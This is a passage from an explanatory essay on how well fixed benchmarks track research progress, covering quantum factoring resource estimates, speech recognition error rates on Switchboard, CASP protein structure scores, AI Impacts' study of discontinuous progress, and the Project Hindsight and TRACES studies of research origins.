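| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 million |
| Caltech, March 2026, smaller machine | 10,000 | about a century | about 370 million |
| Caltech, March 2026, larger machine | 100,000 | about 3 months | about 9 million |
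| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 million |

The last column shows that the number of qubits alone can be misleading. Gidney's 20-fold reduction in qubits in 2025 came with a much longer running time, so the total use of the machine may have fallen very little. The reduction is still valuable, because building a million qubits is probably harder than waiting a week. But a 10,000-qubit machine would take a century, which is too long for almost any codebreaker, so that figure is of little use in predicting when RSA-2048 will become unsafe.

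Each estimate also depends on hardware that doesn't yet exist. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's million qubits include no defective ones. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that the uncorrected kind of error affects each qubit only about once in 100 years, far less often than in any experiment so far. If it happened once an hour, they would need about 45,000 qubits. In May 2025, Google said that existing machines with suitable error rates had only 100 to 1,000 qubits.

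### Who chooses the measure?

One reader of Fortnow's post praised factoring as a measure because "It can't be hyped!" and doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into the field if they judged it by such hard measures. Experts can choose among qubit counts, gate errors, logical errors and paper estimates, and they can nearly always find one that has improved. Many also have a financial interest in the choice. Pappalardo and most of the paper's co-authors work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, and the Caltech researchers have formed a company to build their machine. The term "logical qubit" is also in dispute. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the company Qolab have set four conditions for calling a logical qubit scalable, while a $215 million contest run by the US Department of Energy has its own rules.

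The worry applies much more to the paper estimates than to Λ. Theorists worked out in the 1990s why error rates had to fall below a threshold, long before anyone had good results to advertise. Results on this measure could also be bad, and for years they were, because no experiment before Google's in 2022 had shown larger codes doing better. Teams with rival hardware now report Λ too. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026) describes a machine built from atoms that reached 2.14, the same figure as Google's. If Λ shrank as codes grew, researchers would see the problem long before it showed up in the factoring record.

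Another reader of Fortnow's post compared the field to nuclear fusion, where a combined measure of temperature, density and confinement time has improved dramatically, although no facility has produced more power than it consumes in total. A sceptic could use the same example, since decades of improvement have not yet produced a power station. A good intermediate measure can show that researchers are getting closer, but it doesn't reveal every remaining obstacle. Mark Saffman, a physicist at a company that also builds atomic machines, told Quanta Magazine that he wanted to see the Caltech approach run a million rounds of error correction on 100 or 1,000 qubits. Such a target is useful because someone outside the team set it in advance.

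Fortnow and Gidney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fortnow wrote that factoring is not the wrong measure and that "we're just not ready" for it. Gidney calls it a terrible measure now but expects it to be a good one later.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a test for the period in between. It uses a 512-bit version of the discrete logarithm problem, in which the computer must find what power of a known number leaves a given remainder. Shor's algorithm solves this with the same building blocks it needs to factor RSA-2048, including those that small factorings skip. Anyone can check the answer, and the secret power, at 80 bits, is too long to find by random guessing. Ordinary computers can also solve the problem, so success would show that a quantum computer can run the whole algorithm, but not that it can outperform them. On the proposed design, the test needs 6,656 qubits and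 21 minutes. It is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, but its score would also stay at zero until somebody built an error-corrected machine with thousands of qubits.

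## Speech recognition and protein structure: fixed tests that registered the advance

Researchers in speech recognition and protein structure prediction chose public tests that, unlike the factoring record, gave credit for partial success. Scores improved slowly or not at all for years at a time, but rose soon after better methods arrived. These two fields offer the strongest case for trusting a fixed task to measure progress.

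### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

Speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into text, had no such test in 1969. That year John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, attacked the field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a two-page letter to an acoustics journal. The abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), begins: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous."

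Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, finds two main objections in Pierce's letter. Pierce thought the published results were hard to interpret. Researchers reported figures such as 95% correct, but only for a small vocabulary and a few speakers, and performance fell sharply in harder conditions. He also objected to programs that matched patterns of sound without any theory of speech. He considered them an "artful deception", like the chatbot ELIZA, and thought they were likely to succeed "better and more quickly than science".

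Pierce also argued that people understand speech largely by guessing. On a noisy train, native speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because they know what is likely to come next. A machine that could transcribe anyone's speech would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

Pierce's letter led Bell Labs to stop its research on speech recognition, according to Furui (2015) in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an essay that borrows the letter's title. A visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT resumed the work several years later. Pierce had also chaired a committee whose 1966 report did much to end American funding for machine translation. Speech researchers still had one important sponsor, the US defence research agency DARPA, which funded a programme on speech understanding in the early 1970s and then let it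 lapse.

### The common task method

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, its managers needed results that a sceptic like Pierce could check. In the abstract of a talk published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the linguist Mark Liberman recalls that the new system began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". DARPA has organized most of its speech and language research this way since 1987.

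In this *common task method*, every team trains its program on the same recordings and transcripts. A neutral body, here the government's standards laboratory (now called NIST), withholds other recordings for the test. The teams run their programs on the test recordings and send the output to the laboratory, which scores it by published rules. A team can't choose the easy sentences or speakers, as it could in a demonstration.

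The usual score is the *word error rate*. A scoring program lines up the output with a correct transcript and counts the substitutions *S*, the deletions *D* and the insertions *I*. If the correct transcript has *N* words, then

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose someone says "the ship will leave the port at nine" and the program writes "the sheep will leave port at about nine". It has substituted "sheep" for "ship", deleted the second "the" and inserted "about", which makes three errors in eight words, an error rate of 37.5%. All three errors count equally, although only "sheep" would badly confuse a reader.

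DARPA kept scores from approaching the maximum by introducing harder tasks. The first shared collection, Resource Management, used a small vocabulary and a tightly controlled grammar. After five years, Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* called it "now old" and described a replacement with an unlimited vocabulary and spontaneous speech. Teams then moved on to newspaper text read aloud, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Error rates rose with each new task, so anyone who looked only at the newest score could have mistaken a harder test for worse systems.

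### Telephone conversations, 1995 to 2017

The best-known of these tasks is Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers about assigned topics. The speakers hesitate, interrupt themselves and leave sentences unfinished. The table combines a short history from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) with two later results.

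| Year | Team | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | early Switchboard test | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 2000 test | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 2004 test | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 2000 test | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 2000 test | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 2000 test | 5.5% |

Until about 2010, the leading programs used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, each likely to produce certain sounds. A separate *language model* estimated each word's probability from the two or three words before it. In the early 2010s, several teams replaced part of this system with deep neural networks and reached error rates of 12–14% on the 2000 test. That looks like a gain of one to three points over most of a decade, compared with IBM's 15.2% in 2004.

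Even that small gain is doubtful, because the two tests differ in difficulty. IBM later ran a single system on both and got error rates of 8.0% on the 2000 test and 11.0% on the 2004 test. If the same ratio held for the 2004 system, its 15.2% on the newer test would be equivalent to about 11% on the older one. The first neural systems may therefore have done no better than the best of the old ones. The neural systems were much simpler, though, and Saon and colleagues wrote that neural networks had "levelled the playing field".

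A matched comparison showed the advance more clearly. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft kept the hidden Markov model but used a deep network to match sounds to its states. This cut the error rate on part of a 2003 telephone speech test from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of one third. More elaborate systems had lower error rates, so anyone tracking only the record would have missed the most important result of the period. Because the test was shared, other teams could see the result's value and build on it.

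Many of the later gains were small. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho quotes Liberman's observation that error rates on a shared task tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. On the 2000 test, the error rate fell from 19.3% to 5.5% in 17 years, or about 7% a year. When the error rate is 15%, a 7% cut is only about one percentage point, which is easy to dismiss, but a 7% cut every year halves the error rate in less than ten years.

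*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) shows the same thing within one project at Microsoft. The team started with a system that had an error rate of 8.6% and changed only its language model. Adding a first neural network reduced the rate to 7.6%. Each of the next seven variations gained at most 0.4 percentage points over the one before, and two gained nothing, but together they brought the rate down to 6.6%. Without a fixed test, the team would have struggled to tell which changes were worth keeping.

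This result partly supports Pierce's argument about guessing. Better predictions of the next word removed nearly a quarter of the errors without any change in how the system processed sound, so knowledge of the language does matter, as he said. But the systems learned enough of it from text without anything like a native speaker's intelligence.

Slow gains on this task did not show that the approach had reached its limit. In a 1990s critique, *Speech Recognition Technology*, Stephen Levinson denied that incremental improvement would bring machines to human performance and called for "a revolution in our thinking". Deep networks were arguably a revolution, but the first successful systems used them within the existing framework, and researchers judged those systems on the existing tests.

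### Did the machines match people?

Xiong and colleagues announced in 2016 that their system had reached human parity. Earlier papers had put the human error rate at 4%, a figure Xiong's team traced to a "personal communication". To get a better estimate, they slipped the test recordings into a weekly batch that Microsoft sent to professional transcribers. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% and the machine 5.8%, a difference of roughly 21 words on a test of about 21,400 words.

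IBM checked the claim with more careful transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three people transcribe the recordings and a fourth correct their work.

| Word error rate on the 2000 test | Strangers (Switchboard) | Friends and family (CallHome) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
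| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's measurements put machines close to human performance on the Switchboard test, which uses conversations between strangers, but far from it on calls between friends and relatives. One reason is that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training recordings, although the test wording was new to the systems. IBM's team noted that its models were very good at memorizing the speech patterns of speakers in those recordings.

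The researchers also worried that years of work on the Switchboard test had made its scores too favourable, so they tested the system on four other sets of recordings, which had not been used for more than a decade. A series of improvements to one component reduced its error rate on Switchboard from 8.0% to 7.2%, a relative fall of 10%. On the other four sets, the relative fall was between 8% and 12%, but the error rates after the improvements were much higher, between 9.6% and 10.7%. The Switchboard scores therefore overstated how well the system worked, but measured its improvement fairly accurately.

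The steady trend also helped with forecasting. In 2015 IBM's team extrapolated from past results and predicted that machines would reach human accuracy on this task within ten years. In August 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1%, the same as IBM's best human transcriber.

### The Bitter Lesson

Speech recognition is one of the main examples in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues that in AI research, general methods able to use more computing power have beaten methods built on human insight "by a large margin". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, reasons that computation keeps getting cheaper, but a typical research project is too short to benefit much. Researchers therefore build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Later the gains level off, and a method that relies on search or learning overtakes the system when enough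 computing power becomes available.

Sutton's account of speech recognition fits the history. In the 1970s, one DARPA-funded system, Hearsay, had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge, such as sounds, words and meaning. Its rivals, Dragon and Harpy, each used one fairly simple statistical model for everything. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, co-written by Raj Reddy and James Baker, who worked on these systems, credits later progress mainly to statistical learning, supported by large amounts of data and computing power.

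If Sutton is right, a fixed test can favour the wrong approach for several years. A team that adds expert knowledge will usually score higher at first than a team with a general method and too little computing power. The score will show the general method's success when it comes, but may give little sign of it beforehand. Church and a co-author make the related point in *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) that the next dominant approach usually begins in a research community that looks marginal at the time.

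The lesson is a generalization from past cases. Human insight never disappeared from speech recognition: Microsoft's 2016 system still used pronunciation dictionaries and a smoothing technique based on how neighbouring neurons behave in the part of the brain that processes sound. The economist Brad DeLong accepts the general pattern but asks where it stops (DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*). Search and learning work well on problems where a computer can try many possibilities or learn from many examples, but nobody has established how wide that range of problems is.

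### What the error rate left out

Church had helped bring statistical methods back into language research around 1990, when the field was short of money and needed reliable results. By 2011 he thought the change had gone too far. His generation had picked the "low hanging fruit", the regularities a program can find in short runs of words or sounds. Few students still learned the linguistics they would need when those easy gains ran out.

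One of his examples is stress. In "politics" the stress falls on the first syllable and in "political" on the second, which changes how people pronounce the *l* and the *t*. Listeners notice stress easily, but the recognizers of 2011 made little use of it. Another example is a link between distant words, such as a singular subject and a verb that comes much later in the sentence. The linguist Noam Chomsky had pointed out in the 1950s that a model that uses only the last few words can't capture such links in general. Researchers knew this, but attempts to handle these rare cases usually raised the error rate because they caused more errors in common cases than they fixed in rare ones.

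Church was right about the weakness. The neural language models that Microsoft used in 2016 can use all the preceding words, and they clearly beat the older models. But he expected researchers to fix the weakness by returning to linguistics, with richer descriptions of grammar in translation systems and of stress in speech recognizers. Instead the networks learned many of these patterns from data, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

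Pierce's objection still applies if the aim is to understand speech. An error rate can fall for thirty years while researchers learn little about how people hear, and Pierce would have called that a failure of science. Church points out that Pierce wanted peers to judge science on its merits, and customers to judge applications by speed, cost and quality. Word error rate is a reasonable substitute for the customers' judgement, but it measures very little of the scientific progress. In his paper, published in October 2011, the month Apple released the voice assistant Siri, Church also complained that speech recognition still had no product that almost everyone used every day.

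### Predicting the shapes of proteins

Biologists set up a similar test for predicting protein structure, a problem with a more definite answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well researchers can calculate the shape from the order alone.

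Laboratories supply CASP with proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. The organizers release only each protein's amino acid sequence, teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. Because those results are not yet public, no team can train on them or tune its program to them.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted shape over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

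score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

If 20% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström of their experimentally determined positions, 45% within 2, 70% within 4 and 85% within 8, the prediction scores 55, the average of the four percentages. The 8-ångström limit gives credit for a roughly correct shape, and the 1-ångström limit rewards fine detail. CASP co-founder John Moult has treated a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

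The hardest proteins don't resemble any protein whose shape is known, so teams have nothing to copy. Between 2006 and 2016, the best team's median score on these proteins stayed at about 40 or below. Each CASP contest uses new proteins, and some sets are harder than others, so small changes between contests mean little. Still, after a decade without a clear rise in scores, progress seemed to have stalled.

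### Did the contact measure give early warning?

During those years researchers were improving an intermediate measure, the accuracy of predicted *contacts*. Two amino acids are in contact if they lie close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. Someone who knows enough of the contacts can work out the protein's overall shape.

Comparing related proteins gives clues about which amino acids touch. If a mutation changes one of two touching amino acids, a matching change in the other can keep the protein stable, so the two positions tend to change together across hundreds of related proteins. But two positions may also change together without touching, because both touch a third. Around 2010, several groups used statistical models of the whole chain to separate direct links from these indirect ones. Growing databases of related proteins made the models more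 accurate, and researchers later added neural networks.

CASP's assessors scored contact prediction by precision, the share of a team's most confident predictions that were real contacts. They counted only pairs of amino acids far apart along the chain, in the hardest proteins. The best team's precision was 27% in 2014, 47% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018.

In 2018 the AI company DeepMind entered CASP for the first time with AlphaFold, a program that used a neural network to predict whether amino acids touched and how far apart they were. It produced accurate overall shapes for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next best team did so for 14. Its median score on such targets was nearly 60. In 2020 DeepMind's redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, reached a median of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all targets. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize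 in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

Contact precision gave an early sign of the advance. Between 2014 and 2016 it rose by 20 points while the score for whole shapes remained low, and there was a clear reason to expect better shapes to follow. CASP had assessed contacts since the 1990s, through many years of poor results, so the measure was not chosen afterwards to fit the story.

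The 2016 gains were only a partial warning, however. They were largest for proteins with many known relatives, so an observer could reasonably have doubted that they would extend to the rest. Contact precision also did not indicate how large the 2020 jump would be. Much of that jump came from a new design, in which one network predicted atom positions directly instead of predicting distances for a separate program to assemble. The 2018 contest was a better guide because the headline score itself had improved by then.

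### Why these scores were informative

Keeping the test answers hidden mattered most. CASP's answers were not public when teams made their predictions. By contrast, the QDay Prize went to an entry that worked equally well with random numbers, and software-repair tests used public problems that AI models had partly memorized. Switchboard was weaker than CASP in this respect, because researchers reused the 2000 test for years and it shared speakers with the training data. The Switchboard trend is believable because IBM checked it against the neglected recordings.

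Accurate transcripts and protein shapes are also useful in themselves, whereas few people need a computer to pass for a human in conversation. But a system can transcribe speech without understanding it, or predict a protein's shape without explaining how the chain folds, so researchers who cared mainly about those questions needed other evidence of progress.

Both scores also had room to improve and gave credit for partial success. A speech recognizer with 43% errors could improve to 40%, and a protein model could gain points for getting half the chain right, whereas an all-or-nothing score would have stayed at zero. Even so, CASP's score on the hardest proteins was nearly flat for ten years, although the methods behind its later rise were already improving during the last few. A flat score on a well-designed test is more worrying than a flat score in factoring, but an observer in 2016 who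 looked only at the headline number would still have misjudged progress on protein structure.

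## Systematic studies of past breakthroughs

Well-known stories such as that of the Wright brothers may not be typical of research, so some researchers have applied the same method to many cases. One group searched performance records for sudden jumps. Others started from finished technologies and traced the research that led to them.

### Measuring jumps in years of progress

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress to help judge how likely one was in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who compared engines with bird muscle, was one of the researchers.

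AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) sets out the method. The researchers took a performance measure, estimated how fast it had been improving, and compared each new record with that trend:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / past gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new invention reaches 800. At that rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. Where past growth looked exponential, the researchers extended an exponential curve instead. They also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

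*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends. Ten events produced clear jumps equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five produced clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier records were too short, noisy or inconsistent to make those jumps convincing. The table shows five of the ten largest jumps and two famous advances that are not among the ten.

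| Event | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | ship size | about 400 years |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | crossing speed | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 years |
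| AlexNet, 2012 | error rate on ImageNet | 3 to 6 years |
| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | none above 5 years |

The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share with a clear jump of over 100 years, 32%, is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Even in these trends, such jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

A large jump is also poor evidence of an important advance. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

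In research on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, the foundational advance was a smaller jump than the result that followed it. Physicists had understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found one at around that temperature in a ceramic, a surprising kind of material. The discovery was a jump of 26 years on AI Impacts' scale, and it showed researchers what kind of material to investigate. A year later, a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years.

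### How the Atlantic record jumped in 1919

Until 1919, ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Passenger liners competed for it, and their speeds rose in small steps. In June of that year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts puts their average speed at 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

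Airplanes had gained speed gradually. The Wrights' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the early machines flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing takes a range of about 1,600 miles. For 16 years airplanes got faster and flew farther without affecting the Atlantic record. Once they had enough range to cross, the record rose in a single day to reflect all the speed they had gained since 1903.

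AI Impacts also examined airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump of more than ten years of progress, in 1956. Aircraft development in this period therefore looks gradual when measured by airspeed, even though another measure shows a jump of three and a half centuries.

An observer who had followed the range and speed of airplanes could have predicted the jump. Grace makes this argument about a later record, the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be launched at about 7,000 knots to make even the shortest crossing. Rocket speeds were rising faster than airplane speeds. Anyone who tracked both could have predicted that the first rocket with enough range would also break the speed record by a huge margin, as a Soviet missile did in 1957.

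### AlexNet and the two-year trend

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, set a fixed task. Every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organizers scored the programs on other photographs. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and it made an error only if all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Runner-up's error rate |
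|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. None of its rivals that year matched even the 2011 winner. The organizers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 a turning point and reports that the vast majority of teams used the same type of network in 2013. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organizers ended the classification contest.

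Yet by the standard of the historical study, AlexNet hardly stands out. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was a jump of about 3 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also measures progress on two other scales, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The jump is 4 years if progress is measured by the proportional reduction in the error rate, and 6 years if it is measured by the increase in the number of pictures per error.

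This result is very weak evidence about AlexNet's importance. The earlier trend consisted of two annual results, and a straight line, an exponential curve and many other shapes fit two points. A ten-year jump was also impossible on the plain error scale. A program that made no errors in 2012 would have gained 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a jump of 9.75 years.

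AlexNet beat the next best entry by almost ten points on the same photographs. That single result was enough for most people who followed the contest to change their methods within a year. Researchers later used AlexNet's result as a fixed target to measure how little computation newer programs needed to match it. The winning scores from 2010 and 2011 didn't indicate that neural networks would soon dominate, because the winning programs didn't use them.

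### Penicillin and the wrong denominator

American companies began mass-producing penicillin between 1942 and 1944, and it soon became doctors' preferred treatment for syphilis. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* looks for the drug's effect on American deaths from the disease. The largest departure from the trend in deaths was a drop equal to five years of progress. It came in about 1940, two years before the country had produced enough penicillin for ten patients. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest yearly change, in 1944, was equal to only four years of progress.

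A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may have contributed to the early fall in deaths, although AI Impacts is unsure of the cause. Syphilis usually kills many years after infection, so treatment takes years to lower the number of deaths, as with cancer.

Penicillin doesn't seem to have cured a larger share of the patients who completed their treatment than the older drugs did. The older treatment, injections of arsenic and bismuth compounds over about a year, reportedly cured more than 90% of those who finished it, while early penicillin treatments succeeded in about 80 to 85% of cases. But the older drugs were toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of them to be cured. Penicillin treatment took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it.

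By these figures, the older treatment cured roughly 23 of every 100 patients who started it, and penicillin cured at least 80. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts did not check that doctors defined a cure the same way in both periods. A health official who judged progress by the cure rate among patients who completed treatment would have seen no improvement, even though the share of all patients cured had, by this estimate, more than tripled.

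Penicillin also followed another great advance, Salvarsan, an arsenic drug introduced in 1910. Salvarsan had replaced mercury, which could poison patients and perhaps did little good. AI Impacts' formula divides each gain by the recent rate of progress, so a large improvement soon after another looks ordinary. A minor improvement can count as a jump of decades in a field that has barely moved for a century. The size of a jump in years therefore shows how surprising a result was to someone extending the trend, not how much it mattered.

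### How far the jumps depend on judgement

Grace says that much of the data is at least somewhat unreliable and that the method involves many judgements, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten largest events. Some of the less certain jumps are plainly artifacts of the records. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, mainly because his first was slow. Two obscure 18th-century cotton gins appear more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because so little is known about earlier ones.

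The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a curve that fits this acceleration puts the *Great Eastern* 11 to 13 years ahead.

Grace also found that the 16 trends measuring something other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the uncertain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. If the difference is real, the measures people care about most and work hardest to improve tend to change gradually. Both of the study's AI trends, ImageNet error and the strength of chess programs, fit this pattern.

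Jumps also often mark a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the new ceramics and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### Project Hindsight

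Performance records can show when an advance took effect, but not which research made it possible. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out. Its laboratories and contractors had spent about $10 billion of department money on science and technology since the Second World War, and its managers wanted to know how much this had improved the country's weapons.

The Department of Defense's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 recent weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Each team compared its system with an older one that did the same job and listed the science and technology that only the newer one used. It then traced each item back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams spent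 about three months on each system and counted only events after 1945. They documented 710, which the final report estimates is a third to a half of what a fuller search would have found.

Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who had overseen and directed the project, summarized the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events in 710, came from undirected science, meaning research meant to extend knowledge rather than solve a practical problem. A recognized military need had motivated nearly 95% of the events.

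Many scientists feared that such figures would be used against basic research, but the method could hardly have detected much of that research, because the teams compared each system with its predecessor and left out everything the two had in common. Old and new missiles both depend on Newton's laws of motion, for example, so Newton's work was not counted. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that they had not analysed this common base. According to the 1969 report, people who only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier and knew no quantum theory would hardly have invented the transistor.

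The starting date excluded much of the rest. Basic research aimed at a particular problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. To contribute to a system designed around 1960, research that slow would mostly have had to begin before the war ended, and so before the count started. Sherwin and Isenson said their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

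### TRACES and the opposite answer

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation. Ferrites are magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory. Chemists use matrix isolation to study unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

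The TRACES researchers followed each innovation back as far as the 1850s and identified about 340 key events. They classed about 70% of these as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. The history of ferrites, for instance, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through work on magnetism, ceramics and telecommunications before computer makers used the materials in the early 1950s.

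A third study, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps's *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), dealt with medicine. Comroe and Dripps asked specialists to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous 30 years, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they examined about 4,000 scientific articles and judged 529 essential to those advances. In 41% of these, the scientists were not working on a medical problem.

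| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies traced | 20 military systems | 5 innovations | 10 medical advances |
| Items counted | 710 events | about 340 events | 529 articles |
| Earliest work included | 1945 | 1850s | no fixed limit |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | about 70% | 41% |

Most of the disagreement between the first two studies comes from how far back they looked. In TRACES, nonmission research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before an innovation. A window of about 20 years, like Hindsight's, would have excluded that peak. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about the lag between research and innovation, despite their opposite percentages.

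A long window also biases the result, because research done before anyone has thought of a product can't be aimed at that product. For example, nobody in 1895 could have been trying to improve computer memory, because there were no electronic computers. The undirected share therefore tends to grow the farther back researchers look. The 0.3% and 70% figures each describe a particular stretch of time before a technology was finished, rather than research in general.

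The choice of cases pushed the results in the same directions. Hindsight's weapons were mostly improved versions of existing ones, and engineers can often improve a device with what they already know. TRACES covered new kinds of product. Two of them, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are laboratory tools, so it is unsurprising that they came out of science. Comroe and Dripps also started from exceptional successes, but in a field where many researchers have patients in mind, which may be why their figure falls between the other two.

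Each study's conclusions also favoured its sponsor. The Department of Defense concluded that it had paid, directly or indirectly, for about 95% of the knowledge its weapons used, and the National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations originated in basic research. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, sides with the Department and accuses the Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Department's results. TRACES did use a small and favourable sample. But Hindsight's figure of 0.3% is no better a measure of what undirected science contributes, for the reasons Hindsight's own directors gave.

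### What tracing successes leaves out

All three studies began with technologies that worked. They show that successful inventions often rest on old research with no practical aim, but not how often such research leads to anything. If 70% of the key events came from undirected research, but undirected projects made up 90% of all research at the time, a directed project would have been almost four times as likely to contribute. If undirected projects made up only half of the total, they would have been the more likely to contribute. To find out, someone would have to start with a list of research projects, including the forgotten ones, and follow them forward.

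A long lag doesn't show that a line of research will succeed, because research that failed would have looked the same in the meantime. Expert opinion was of limited help in telling successes from failures. Hindsight's teams examined a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognized experts. They found that the researchers' colleagues had commonly known about the work but disagreed sharply about its merit, and that the successful researchers had left the group and found funding elsewhere. The report recommends keeping several sources of funding for every field, so that one group's low opinion can't end a line of work.

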